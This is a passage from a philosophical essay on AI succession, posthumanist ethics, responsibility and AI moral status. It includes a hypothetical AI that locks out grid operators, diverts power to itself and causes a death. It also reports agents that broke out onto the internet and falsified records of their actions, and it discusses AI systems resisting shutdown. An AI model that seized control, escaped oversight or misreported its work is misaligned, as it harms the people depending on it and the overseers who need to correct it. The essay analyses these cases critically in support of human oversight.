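| Consent and self-government | Strong | Consent is unclear, but loss of self-government still counts | Consent is no obstacle, but self-government may be |
| Partiality | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
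| Existing value | Strong | Moderate | Moderate, though a large gain could outweigh it |
| Other living beings | Depends on the AI | Depends on the AI | Depends on the AI |

The case against displacement based on the interests of people now alive gets weaker the longer displacement takes to happen. A child born this year may still be alive in 2110, so a change that takes fifty years will affect billions of people who are alive today, but one that begins in two hundred years will affect none of them directly. Even a fast change might leave people alive today richer, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

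Gradual change also makes consent less clear, but Pettit's objection still applies because it concerns the power people end up living under, not how quickly they got there. Cohen's argument is weaker against slow change than against sudden replacement, because each step may keep most of what people value. Pugh and colleagues similarly argue that changing some human traits through enhancement may be a way to preserve others.

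Partiality is the weakest reason to oppose a willing handover. It permits people to take their own side but doesn't require them to, and if everyone on that side wants to give up power, loyalty to them may even be a reason to go along. Personal value also fades when people stop caring. Particular value can remain, since *David* would still be a great statue if everyone had grown tired of it.

In practice, a handover that everyone alive accepts is close to impossible. About a quarter of the world's population is under fifteen, and most of them are too young to decide this. But suppose all the adults agree without pressure, and the children later agree too. It then matters whether people can change their minds. Pettit imagines someone who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. The friend will refuse to hand it over immediately,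 but the drinker is still in control because he set the terms and can end the arrangement. If humanity could take power back in the same way, it would have delegated its power rather than lost it.

An irrevocable handover would leave people not yet born under a power they had never accepted and couldn't remove. A successionist can point out that every generation makes choices for the next, but later generations can amend a constitution or leave a religion. Pettit doesn't think consent makes domination acceptable even for those who give it, so someone who willingly sells himself into slavery is still unfree. If his grandchildren were born into slavery, they would have a stronger complaint, because they never consented.

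But if people also stopped having children, as in Shiller's proposal, there would be no grandchildren to object. So Pettit's objection counts more heavily against keeping humans as contented pets than against letting them peacefully die out, while Cohen's counts more heavily against letting them die out. Almost the only objections left to a willing extinction with kind and happy successors are the loss of something valuable and any risk to other creatures. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* thinks it is illegitimate to rule out every form of succession now, but also urges great care before making irreversible changes. That seems reasonable for this extreme case. The remaining objections might not be decisive, but they give people a reason to wait, since people can choose extinction later but can't undo it.

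### What posthumanists can accept

Critical posthumanists can adopt the first and last grounds without changing their views. People and animals can both suffer, and decentering the human has never meant ignoring human suffering. The only difficulty is that harm to other beings sometimes counts against humans too.

Self-government seems harder for posthumanists to accept, because they distrust the picture of a self-owning individual who is free from everyone else's will. But freedom in Pettit's sense doesn't require this independence. People can rely on one another and on machines for almost everything, as Hayles's sailors did, and still be free if no person or machine they rely on has unchecked power over them. This also fits Braidotti's complaint about technology companies, which is largely that nobody can hold them to account.

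Cohen's conservatism, a bias in favor of keeping existing valuable things, is compatible with decentering humans if people apply it widely. It then also protects wetlands, languages and old cities, and treats humanity as one valuable thing among many. Posthumanists would object to preserving a fixed human nature, but Cohen's view doesn't require everything about us to stay the same.

Posthumanists will have the most trouble with partiality. Williams thinks we can judge our own importance only from the human point of view, and he is content to do so. He is therefore not a human exceptionalist, but he does treat the human viewpoint as the standard, which posthumanists want to stop doing. Herbrechter would agree that humans can't step outside their own perspective, but he would say they should keep questioning it.

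Posthumanists might do better with a version of partiality based on shared history. Pugh and colleagues restrict it to humans because only humans took part in the history that produced our distinctive abilities. Haraway could reply that dogs have shared our lives for at least 14,000 years. If loyalty grows out of a shared life, we owe some to dogs too. A newly built AI system would have a weaker claim to our loyalty, at least until we had lived with it for a while.

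## Whether posthumanist ethics can condemn an AI takeover

Posthumanists can borrow good reasons to oppose a takeover from republicans such as Pettit and conservatives such as Cohen. The weaker version of the charge against posthumanism is that it has to borrow these reasons because it has no norms firm enough to support an objection. This is most plausible for writers who spread agency so widely across people and things that nobody seems to be to blame.

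In a hypothetical case, an electricity company installs an AI system to balance supply and demand. One winter night the system locks the operators out and diverts power from a town to the data centres it runs on. A woman who depends on a home ventilator dies. Nobody told the system to do any of this. Anyone who condemns what happened should be able to say who did wrong and whom they wronged. In a milder version, the system seizes the grid and runs it very well, with fewer power cuts than before, but nobody can ever take it back.

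### Agency without a single agent

The political theorist Jane Bennett and the physicist-turned-philosopher Karen Barad are leading figures in *new materialism*, a movement close to critical posthumanism. Both reject the picture of active humans using passive things.

In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett (2010) borrows the term *actant* from the sociologist Bruno Latour for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. Actants form temporary groupings that Bennett calls *assemblages*, and no member fully controls what the assemblage does. A power grid, for example, is an assemblage of cables, electrons, computer programs, laws and people who want to make money. In an interview, *Agency, Nature and Emergent Properties* (Khan, 2013), she says that a human differs from a stone, but that neither has real agency alone. In her view, agency always belongs to a collective of humans and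 nonhumans, an idea theorists call *distributed agency*.

This fits well with the flat ontology that many critical posthumanists favour. But Bennett's own ontology is less flat than her critics sometimes suggest. She grants that power is uneven within an assemblage and that humans can form intentions and reflect on their actions. She treats humans and things as equals only "up to a point", to correct a habit of overlooking nonhuman things.

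Hollin, Forsyth and colleagues trace Barad's conception of the material world to quantum physics in *(Dis)entangling Barad*. Light behaves like a wave in one experimental apparatus and like particles in another, and the physicist Niels Bohr concluded that nobody can describe the light separately from the apparatus. Barad extends this to everything, holding that things get their boundaries from their relations, a process Barad calls "intra-action". According to *On the Dubious Merit of Ontologizing Bohr*, Barad calls the opposite belief, that things have their own boundaries before they interact, "metaphysical individualism" and thinks it leads us to split the world into human subjects and nonhuman objects.

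For Barad, agency isn't something that anyone has. It happens as relations change. The company, its operators and the AI system are therefore not three suspects in a line-up, because where one ends and the next begins depends on how they work together. (It is a long way from photons to electricity companies, and someone can accept Bohr's account of the first without Barad's account of the second.)

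### Who caused the 2003 blackout?

Bennett's main example is the blackout of 14 August 2003, when about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. Power lines in Ohio had sagged into trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed to trim. A software fault had also silenced the alarms in its control room, and the operators didn't know the alarms had failed for more than an hour.

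Bennett adds other contributors, including unstable flows of electrons, wildfires, the deregulation of energy trading and Americans' demand for electricity. She finds it hard to hold FirstEnergy's people responsible in the strongest, most punitive sense, because "autonomy and strong responsibility seem to me to be empirically false". She denies that individuals can bear *full* responsibility for their effects, but she includes selfish intentions among the sources of harm and regards corporations as one place where reformers can intervene. Cubitt (2010) therefore goes too far in taking her to argue that the company was not responsible for what happened.

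She is right that large systems often fail without a single culprit. When a winter storm brought down much of the Texas grid in February 2021, at least 63 people died, many from hypothermia. *Dark Thoughts*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how responsibility in such a complex system is spread so widely that "no one" turned off the power. The search for a culprit can also end with the wrong person, such as a night-shift operator who could not have known what the software was doing. In *Vectoral Agents*, Markelj and Celis Bueno argue that attributing such outcomes to persons is a political technique that persists even as people delegate more tasks to machine learning.

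But an account of responsibility should help people prevent the next blackout. A joint American and Canadian task force identified specific failures at FirstEnergy, and its first recommendation was to make reliability standards compulsory. Congress did so in 2005, with fines of up to a million dollars a day. The task force could recommend compulsory standards because it distinguished between the trees and the company that had failed to trim them. Bennett overlooked these results when she told Khan that the authorities had looked for some executive or trader to punish and had left the workings of the grid alone, so that the danger remained the same. Ivakhiv (2010), in *vibrant food & energy matters*, likes the idea of distributed agency but thinks Bennett's chapter illustrates her thesis without necessarily advancing it, and that a more complete analysis of the blackout would be worthwhile.

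### Malm and Hornborg on agency and consequences

Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, two human ecologists at Lund University, think that theorists such as Bennett make it too easy for the powerful to escape blame. In *The Progress of This Storm* (2018), a book about climate change, Malm accepts that people are made of the same matter as everything else, but insists that they have properties coal lacks, above all the ability to act on intentions. Some people decided to dig up coal and burn it, and they or their successors can decide to stop. Malm argues that if we attribute agency to everything, we lose sight of the people who could have acted differently.

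Hornborg states his position in the title of a 2017 article, "Artifacts Have Consequences, Not Agency". A dam can flood a valley, but it has no purposes. People who treat it as an agent stop asking who built it and who profits from it. Hornborg compares this to what Marx called fetishism, in which people mistake relations among themselves for powers of objects.

The distinction works well for the 2003 blackout. Bennett writes that preventing future blackouts will take courage from Congress, but that "reactive power" will also have to do its part. Reactive power keeps the voltage steady in a grid, but it can't travel far along a line, and engineers have to respect that limit. Unlike reactive power, though, members of Congress can respond to an argument or a threat of losing their seats.

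An AI system that seizes a power grid and locks out its operators is a harder case for Malm and Hornborg. If investigators assume the system has no more agency than a dam, they will treat the lockout as an ordinary fault and may not expect the system to resist repairs. If the system pursues goals and chooses means to achieve them, it has at least some of what Malm requires for agency. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems have intentions, but a critic of new materialism can accept that they might without attributing intentions to the grid's cables.

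Even if the system is an agent, its makers are still to blame. A dog has goals too, and if it bites a child we blame the owner who left the gate open. The company was negligent, whatever it intended, because it gave a system control of the grid without finding out what goals the system had learned or keeping a manual override beyond its reach.

A posthumanist can agree with all of this, because partial responsibility is enough for blame. If two factories each pour half of a fatal dose of poison into a river, neither is the only cause of the deaths, but a court can still punish both. The same point answers a more radical argument about chatbots. *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models* (Celis Bueno and Markelj, 2024) reports the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel's claim that producing a text jointly with a machine undermines "authority, authorship, and responsibility".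 It does undermine the idea of an author who is the only source of the words, but a newspaper editor can be liable for printing a libel without being its only source.

### An account of what exists doesn't settle what matters

Condemning the company also requires saying whom it wronged. Bennett could describe the overheated cables, the data centres and the woman on the ventilator as actants that the event affected. But only the woman died, and a theory that didn't distinguish her from a cable would be useless for identifying whom the company wronged.

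Posthumanists can reply that a flat ontology describes what exists and doesn't settle what matters. A doctor may believe that a patient and a tumour are made of the same kind of matter and still know which one to save. Bennett reasons this way. When Khan asked whether we should extend ethical generosity even to viruses, Bennett answered that we can't love HIV, because it causes too much suffering. She thinks people have a responsibility to notice the effects of the assemblages they belong to, and to change those assemblages so that they cause less suffering. In *Vibrant Matter*, she begins from a concern for "human survival and happiness" and expresses outrage at the torture of prisoners in Iraq. Bennett could easily call the woman's death a wrong.

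In *Ontological and cultural humanism*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan similarly distinguishes the belief that humans have irreducible powers of their own from a commitment to the human as an inviolable category. Someone can hold either without the other. In *Dehumanisation or Humanism Without Humans*, Herbrechter (2024) takes from the philosopher Richard Rorty the practical lesson that we need to know what we want and fight for it without claiming moral superiority.

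This reply meets the complaint about ranking outcomes, but Bennett condemns suffering on grounds that a utilitarian could share and that depend little on her account of matter. She more or less accepts this, since she told Khan that the connection between the vitality of things and ethical life is "indirect". A concern with suffering also does not help to condemn the milder takeover, in which nobody suffers.

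Barad can't easily make the same reply. Rekret (2016) argues that Bennett, Braidotti and Barad collapse ontology and ethics into each other. The criticism is rather unfair to Bennett, but Barad embraces the idea and coined "ethico-onto-epistem-ology" to express that ethics, being and knowing are inseparable. Barad therefore needs norms that come from the theory itself.

### Responsibility within relationships

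In Barad's view, nobody stands outside the relations that make up the world. People help draw the boundaries between things, so they are accountable for what those boundaries exclude. Barad adds that humans aren't the only active beings, but that this never justifies shifting our responsibility onto others. Haraway expresses a related idea by spelling responsibility as "response-ability", by which she means that people have to cultivate their capacity to respond to the needs of others.

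Grid operators already draw boundaries of this kind. When electricity runs short, they cut off some neighbourhoods and spare others, such as those that share a circuit with a hospital. If the company let its AI system learn which places it could cut off, and never asked the town, it allowed the town to become expendable. Barad's approach draws attention to that decision, which the company made long before the night of the takeover, and implies that the company wronged everyone in the town, not only the woman who died.

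This ethics also gives posthumanists grounds to object to the milder takeover. People would still depend on the grid but could not make the system respond to them. They would also lose much of their ability to respond to each other. A nurse who noticed that a ward was too cold could report it, but if the system did not act, neither she nor anyone she called could overrule it. Haraway could call that a bad relationship without believing that humans are superior.

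It is less clear what to do when responsibilities conflict. Suppose an engineer can save the woman by cutting power to the data centres, which would destroy the AI system. Knowing that she has a relationship with both doesn't tell the engineer which to choose. The essay *there are no extinctions in relations without bodies* quotes the philosopher Zipporah Weisberg's complaint that posthumanists often theorise "at the expense of genuine ethical analysis". That is harsh, but a list of everything the engineer is entangled with wouldn't help her much. Haraway could reply that no formula will make such choices for us, and that we usually learn more from close attention to the case than from a general rule. Here we would learn that the woman can suffer and die, whereas nobody knows whether the system can suffer. This seems a sufficient reason to save her, but it depends on a view about moral status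 as well as on relationships.

A posthumanist who wants the engineer to keep her switch may also seem to be returning to anthropocentrism. In *Re-thinking "Human-centric" AI*, the political theorist Nandita Biswas Mellamphy (2021) notes that critical posthumanism doesn't require people to give up oversight altogether. She regards this position as a weak form of anthropocentrism and, drawing on Roden, contrasts it with a speculative posthumanism that would remove humans from "the seat of command". But oversight doesn't always imply a special status. Two people who share a bank account can each have the right to stop a large withdrawal without either outranking the other.

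### Does the AI's gain outweigh our loss?

Braidotti's *affirmative ethics* offers a more definite standard, judging a relation by whether it increases or reduces what the beings in it can do. This comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who held that every being strives to persist and to increase its power to act. In *Intelligence, Affirmative Ethics and the Anti-Fascist Life* (Braidotti, 2025), the practice involves reworking pain, anger and fear by coming to understand their sources, so "affirmative" doesn't mean cheerful. The practice is also collective and democratic, and people remain accountable for what they do.

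Capacity in this sense is more than a count of someone's abilities. *Working the edges of Posthuman disability studies*, an article about young people with life-limiting impairments, quotes a woman called Lucy, who is losing abilities and needs more medical intervention as her condition worsens, but describes her life as joyful and full. She has become a patient leader, and people tell her that she has probably contributed more in that role than she would have as a doctor. Lucy has gained a voice within relationships of heavy dependence on other people and technology, whereas people in the milder takeover might get excellent care but lose their voice.

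The standard's implications for a takeover depend on how we apply it. Suppose, for illustration, that the people of a region start with 100 units of capacity and the AI system with 20. After the takeover, the people have 40, a loss of 60, and the system has 200, a gain of 180. The total has doubled from 120 to 240. In a slave revolt, by comparison, the slaves might gain 80 units and their owners lose 30.

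| How to apply the standard | AI takeover | Slave revolt |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all gains and losses | Acceptable (+120) | Acceptable (+50) |
| Nobody may lose capacity | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ignore capacity that consists in dominating others | Wrong | Acceptable |

Adding up capacities to act favours the AI system whenever it gains more capacity than people lose. This supports successionism even more than Shiller's argument does. His artificial beings have to be conscious, because he cares about how well their lives go. But a machine with no experiences could still have an enormous capacity to act, so on this measure an unconscious grid controller could outweigh a whole region of people.

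A rule against reducing what any being can do would condemn an AI takeover, but it would also protect slave owners from losing their power over the people they enslaved. It would even make curing an infection wrong, because a cure reduces what the bacteria can do.

The third approach gives the right answer in both cases and is probably closest to what Braidotti intends. Following Spinoza, she distinguishes *potestas*, power that restricts others, from *potentia*, power that enables. The owners lose only potestas, which they had no claim to. If the system's extra capacity is power over people who can't refuse it, that gain doesn't count in its favour. The milder takeover is wrong for the same reason, even if the electricity is reliable. This is close to Pettit's objection to unchecked power, but Braidotti can derive it from Spinoza.

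*Posthuman Ethics for AI* (Braidotti, 2025) calls for participation, consultation and regulation, for instance along the lines the European Commission has proposed. Braidotti rejects a general appeal to "the defence of humanity" because she worries about who gets left out, so she would want to know which towns the company consulted. Her proposals are mostly ways to control companies, which makes them useful before a takeover, when a regulator can fine a company that still runs its grid. After the takeover, the company can't obey an order to hand back control because it no longer has it.

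The standard works less well if the AI systems don't dominate anyone. Suppose they build their own power stations in a desert and do brilliant science, while the human economy slowly comes to depend on what they produce. Their new abilities are potentia, and people have lost influence without anyone taking it from them. Braidotti can count the loss as bad, but she needs another principle to say whether the gain makes up for it. She could refuse to weigh the gain against the loss, since she never proposed a unit of capacity. That would stop a successionist from claiming that the gain is greater, but Braidotti couldn't claim the reverse either.

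*Posthuman Affirmative Business Ethics*, an article on relations between humans and animals, says that affirmative ethics rejects the idea that any human or nonhuman body is disposable. This principle rules out letting people starve so that machines can flourish, even if that would increase total flourishing. It doesn't clearly rule out keeping people alive and comfortable but with little influence. Braidotti might answer that she cares about what people can still become, and that a *permanent* loss of influence would close off most of those possibilities. This is her best argument against gradual disempowerment, because it doesn't require anyone to have acted wrongly.

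If AI systems are among the beings whose capacities matter, an engineer's power to shut them down also looks like potestas, or power over others. A posthumanist could answer that a system that can cut off a town's electricity should be subject to restraint, as a human operator would be. But this is an argument about fair checks on power, not just about who can do more.

### A warning from inside the field

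Treating AI as just another lively form of matter may be the more dangerous mistake. *Humanism strikes back?* (Cadman, Tanner and Pang, 2025) separates "technical self-development", meaning technical development that humans don't supervise, from "post-dualist self-development", which refers more broadly to development as posthumanists understand it, without a sharp division between humans and the rest of the material world. Cadman, Tanner and Pang argue that unsupervised technical development differs in kind from other material agency, and that posthumanists urgently need to take account of this.

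The tree that grew into a power line in 2003 was, in Bennett's terms, an actant. It didn't learn to avoid the power company's trimming crews, but an AI system that changes without supervision might learn to avoid the safeguards people have set up. A company therefore needs to test the system again after every change and keep the override physically separate from it. Someone who regards the tree and the AI system simply as two actants has no reason to take these precautions.

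A posthumanist might object that if AI systems differ in kind from cables and trees, perhaps humans do too, and the old boundaries return. But things can differ in what they do without differing in worth. Bennett already accepts that different materials have different powers, so she could accept this distinction too. The category does refer to human supervision, but using it doesn't commit anyone to thinking that the world exists for people, just as seismologists don't commit themselves to that view by paying special attention to faults near cities.

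Cadman, Tanner and Pang also warn that posthumanists who ignore these issues could end up promoting technologies that strengthen humanism. Companies often design and advertise AI as an improved human mind, and use it to extend human control over the rest of the world. Theorists who welcome AI as a blow to human arrogance, because a talking machine seems to undermine the idea that language makes humans special, may be helping those companies sell it.

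Something like this has already happened in education. In *The Transhumanist Creep*, Bartosch (2021) describes how posthumanist ideas turn into enthusiasm for technology once they reach publishers and classrooms. Books that criticise transhumanism have shiny cyborgs on their covers. One proposed lesson invited pupils to imagine their perfect robot, and the boys came up with superheroes while the girls chose robots for care and housework. Bartosch admits that this evidence is circumstantial, and none of it shows that posthumanists have made a takeover more likely.

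The legal risk may be more serious. Carrigan, in *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim of LLM personhood*, worries that posthumanists have unintentionally provided a basis for treating language models as legal persons. The electricity company's lawyers would probably want to argue that the AI system was a separate person and that the company wasn't liable for what it did.

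Cadman, Tanner and Pang want posthumanists to assess particular technologies, so that their ethics can inform regulation and research priorities. This would answer much of the complaint that posthumanism is too vague to guide anyone. But supervised and unsupervised development still need to be distinguished carefully, because people can be assigned to supervise a system without being able to tell when something goes wrong. FirstEnergy's operators were on duty throughout the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, but the alarms on their screens had stopped working.

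## Whether moral concern for AI systems means giving them power

Suppose the AI system that seized the power grid could suffer. The engineer would then have a reason to look for a way to save the woman without destroying the system, but she wouldn't yet have a reason to leave it in charge of the grid. Some people who want to protect AI systems overlook this difference, and so do some who fear what protecting them would lead to.

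### Pigs, children and companies

*Moral status*, or mattering for one's own sake, is easy to confuse with three other things. A being has *legal personhood* if it can hold rights and duties in its own name, for instance by owning a house or signing a contract. It has a *political voice* if it has a recognised say in collective decisions, usually through a vote. It has *control* if it decides what happens and nobody can overrule it.

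| | Moral status | Legal personhood | Vote | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | Yes | No | No | No |
| Six-year-old child | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | No | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Adult citizen of a democracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, a paper on how American law might treat AI persons, Alexander and Simon (2026) point out that many states protect animals as sentient beings without making them persons. A child is a legal person and can inherit a house, which a guardian has to manage, but can't vote. A company is also a legal person and can own a house, but nobody thinks it has feelings. An adult citizen can vote but has little control, because theirs is one ballot among millions and whoever wins the election can lose the next one. Control doesn't require sentience, legal personhood or a vote, since an unconscious grid controller that had locked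 everyone out would have it.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) divides the rights of persons into protections, such as the right not to be tortured, and powers, such as the rights to vote and own property. Moral status leads most directly to protections. If a pig can suffer, that is a reason not to hurt it, but people don't generally treat it as a reason to let the pig own property.

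None of this shows that AI systems should remain, like pigs, without political power. Children can't vote because they lack judgement, and they get the vote when they grow up. An AI system that reasons better than most government ministers doesn't lack judgement. If it also had moral status, refusing it a vote might look more like the past exclusion of women than the exclusion of children.

Unlike the women who demanded the vote, an AI system could copy itself. If each copy had a vote, a system that could run 41 million copies by polling day would win every election in a country with 40 million other voters. It is also unclear what would get the vote, because a single language model runs as a huge number of brief, overlapping conversations. But even if someone solved these practical problems, equality would support only an equal share of power, and the women who demanded the vote weren't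 asking for an irrevocable right to govern men.

### Sebo on priority and numbers

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, uses analytic ethics rather than posthumanist theory to argue against human exceptionalism. *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (Sebo, 2024) summarises the argument of his book *The Moral Circle* (2025). He starts from the widely accepted premise that a being matters if it can consciously feel good or bad and consciously pursue its own goals. Nobody knows exactly which beings can. Sebo proposes that if there is at least a one in a thousand chance that a being matters, people should give it some consideration when their decisions affect it. He thinks all vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems meet this standard.

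That may sound like a low threshold, but few parents would use a car seat that failed once in a thousand journeys. And "some consideration" might not amount to much in a particular case.

Sebo defines human exceptionalism as the view that humans *always* take priority. People could hold this view without believing that humans have a higher worth, since they could also put humans first out of partiality. He accepts that humans may often deserve priority now, because we may have a greater capacity for welfare than an ant does and because our lives are more entangled with each other's. But he expects humans to share the future with vast numbers of small minds and a few very large ones, such as advanced AI systems. The small minds could together outweigh us, and a large one might have a greater capacity for welfare than any human.

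Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show how far this kind of reasoning could go. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they count as much as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. For AI, they imagine people living modestly as janitors on a planet covered in server farms. The farms have a 1 per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful minds. If each mind would count as much as a person, their expected value equals that of a trillion people, about 120 times the number alive.

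Sebo's own recommendations are much gentler. He thinks humanity is still at an early stage of its education and may prioritise itself to an extent, and he looks for policies that help everyone, such as developing AI slowly. But he thinks we might have a duty to devote most of our resources to nonhumans if we ever become able to do so sustainably. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that the mild advice fits the principles, and compare it to telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less. They take no position on whether readers should accept the radical conclusion or treat its absurdity as a reason to reject the principles.

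Even the radical conclusion is about who benefits rather than who decides. Parents may spend most of their time and money on a newborn, but they still decide where the family lives. People could similarly owe AI minds a great deal and still decide how to provide it. But people who had to spend nearly everything on others would not live comfortably and would have little freedom left.

However, unlike the ants, the server farms don't exist yet, and someone would have to build them. If creating a hundred trillion minds would oblige everyone else to serve them, people have a strong reason to want a say before anyone creates them.

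### Who gains when a product gets legal standing?

Braidotti goes further than Sebo's summary does by bringing in law. In May 2025 Carrigan repeated an earlier criticism that Braidotti treats legal standing for nonhumans as progressive in itself. Legal standing works well for nature. For example, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 so that people can go to court in its name. But Carrigan suggests that if a factory's robots had legal standing, the firm could use it to fend off legal challenges over mass redundancies. A firm might also claim that its profile of a customer has some legal independence, which would make it harder for the customer to get her data back.

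Carrigan gave the example of a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued. Character.AI replied that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred her claim. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, worried that courts might start to protect chatbots' output as speech just as people were coming to believe that chatbots deserve moral rights, and Carrigan took up this worry.

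The case ended without a decision on whether a language model's output is speech. In a preliminary ruling, the judge let the suit go ahead because she was "not prepared to hold" that it is, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by a free-speech organisation that found the court's reasoning cursory. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, whose author thinks the First Amendment does cover chatbots, still treats the question as unresolved. Other families have brought similar suits, some against OpenAI, according to the Associated Press (2026), so another judge may have to decide it.

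The case supports Carrigan's suspicion of firms better than the worry about personhood. Character.AI wanted protection for itself, and it didn't need its chatbot to be a person for that, any more than a publisher needs a novel to be one.

Carrigan doesn't blame Braidotti for the lawsuit, and Braidotti could accept the criticism without giving up legal standing for the river. A legislature could specify that giving an AI system legal standing never reduces the liability of the people who built or deployed it. Hoel and Aguirre similarly propose registering AI systems and keeping their decisions readable in court, so that nobody can use the systems to avoid liability.

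Carrigan also wants a way to reject personhood for chatbots that doesn't rest on human abilities, because machines keep acquiring those. Carrigan finds promise in the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati's "relational humanism", which looks for what is human in people's relationships. This approach would also suit many posthumanists. But plenty of users already feel they have a relationship with a chatbot, so someone would still have to explain why those relationships don't count.

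### Is it bigotry to keep control?

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks appeals to moral concern can also make people ashamed to defend humanity. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), he tried to explain why successionist beliefs might spread whether or not they are true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that humanity's replacement would be moral progress relieves the discomfort this causes. Kulveit thinks the idea of widening the moral circle is well suited to this, because many people in the West grew up with civil-rights activists as their heroes. Once they accept the charge of speciesism, someone who defends humanity looks like a bigot to them.

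Kulveit leaves open the possibility that AI systems matter morally. He calls flat denials of this unsound and expects AI systems to undermine such denials by arguing on their own behalf. Many people may need little persuading. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) mentions a University of Waterloo survey of 300 Americans, in which 67 per cent attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

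One commenter objected that Kulveit shouldn't psychologise political opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same piece about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit had put some counterarguments in an appendix, including that most people want their children to inherit the future, and he conceded that it would have been better to use several ideologies as examples than one. Another commenter doubted his claim that successionist beliefs relieve a fear, because many successionists seem never to have felt it.

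The objection is a good one, since slavery was wrong even though some abolitionists probably enjoyed feeling heroic. A direct answer to the accusation of bigotry is that a bigot gives the other group's interests too little weight or none, while someone who wants humans to keep control of the future can also oppose cruelty to AI systems, and might even support some legal rights for them. This isn't a complete defence, because colonial governors also claimed to care about the people they ruled. People who keep control also need a reason for it that they could honestly give to the AI systems.

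### Does protecting models make them harder to control?

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced new rules about abusive behaviour toward its models, in effect from 12 November. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and its exemptions, which include ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. According to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026), the company enforces the ban mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, and the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. Anthropic first gave some Claude models this ability in August 2025. Claude therefore has a protection and one very small power, which Anthropic can take back at any time.

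Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks moral concern for AI systems is dangerous. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) points out that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. He expects a model trained this way to act as though it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and he fears that people may be unable to control it. The argument doesn't require the model to be conscious, because a system that behaved as if it had rights could resist a shutdown just as effectively without feeling wronged.

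Suleyman's most alarming evidence is an incident involving about 1,200 AI agents whose simple objective was to maximise their score on a benchmark. The agents built a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it, broke out onto the internet and falsified records of what they had done. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they had rights, which might well have been worse. But they did all this to raise a score, so the incident supports the takeover argument and is very weak evidence about the effects of model welfare.

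Researchers could test his claim more directly by training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on passages about its possible moral status, and comparing how often each resists a shutdown. If the passages made a large difference, Suleyman would have a strong case for removing them. He wouldn't have a case for letting users torment the model. (The two are hard to keep entirely separate, because future models will probably learn about the ban from public text. Pigs don't read animal-welfare law.)

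He also argues that training makes a model's testimony about itself worthless. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it was conscious at 15 to 20 per cent. If Anthropic taught it to be uncertain, that figure is weak evidence, but a denial from a model that Microsoft had taught to deny consciousness would be equally weak. Suleyman thinks consciousness is very likely biological, yet he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious, according to Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*. By his own argument, that evidence would have to come from models' internal workings rather than their statements.

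*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gives safety researchers a reason to study AI welfare even if they have no interest in philosophy. If an AI system has internal states that work like distress, those states will affect its behaviour whether or not it feels anything.

Welfare and safety can still conflict. Robert Long, Sebo and Toni Sims have argued that some standard safety practices would be ethically doubtful if models had interests. Many safety tests, for example, deceive the model about its situation, as Anthropic's blackmail experiment did. Psychologists also deceive human volunteers, under rules that require the deception to be necessary and limit the harm it may do. Similar rules for AI tests would reduce the conflict while allowing the tests to continue.

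### Keeping the ability to refuse

If AI minds with moral status did arrive, people would need to be able to refuse particular decisions by those minds, and to end the whole arrangement if it went badly. Several prominent figures, including Suleyman and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, fear that AI rights would stand in the way of switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that the law could distinguish a kill-switch, which deletes a system, from an off-switch, which stores it so that it can resume exactly where it stopped. Deleting an AI person would violate something like a right to life. Storing it would restrict only its liberty, and the law already restricts people's liberty for the sake of public safety, for example through quarantine and detention before trial. (They don't think today's language models qualify as persons, and they don't recommend building systems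 that would.)

This seems right but incomplete, because a court order is useless if nobody can carry it out. Even with an override, the locked-out grid operators would have needed enough skill to run the grid without the system. AI systems also act much faster than courts, so in an emergency the suspension would have to come before the hearing. The hearing would still have to take place, because an indefinite suspension that nobody reviews is not very different from deletion.

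Hoel and Aguirre believe that almost any rights for AI would put society on a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. They report that at least four American states already prohibit AI personhood, while Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run alone. Their worry is most convincing for property, because AI systems could come to own more than people do without stealing or voting. Suppose people own 100 units of wealth and AI systems own 1. If AI wealth grows by 20 per cent a year and human wealth by 2 per cent, AI systems will own more than people do in the twenty-ninth year.

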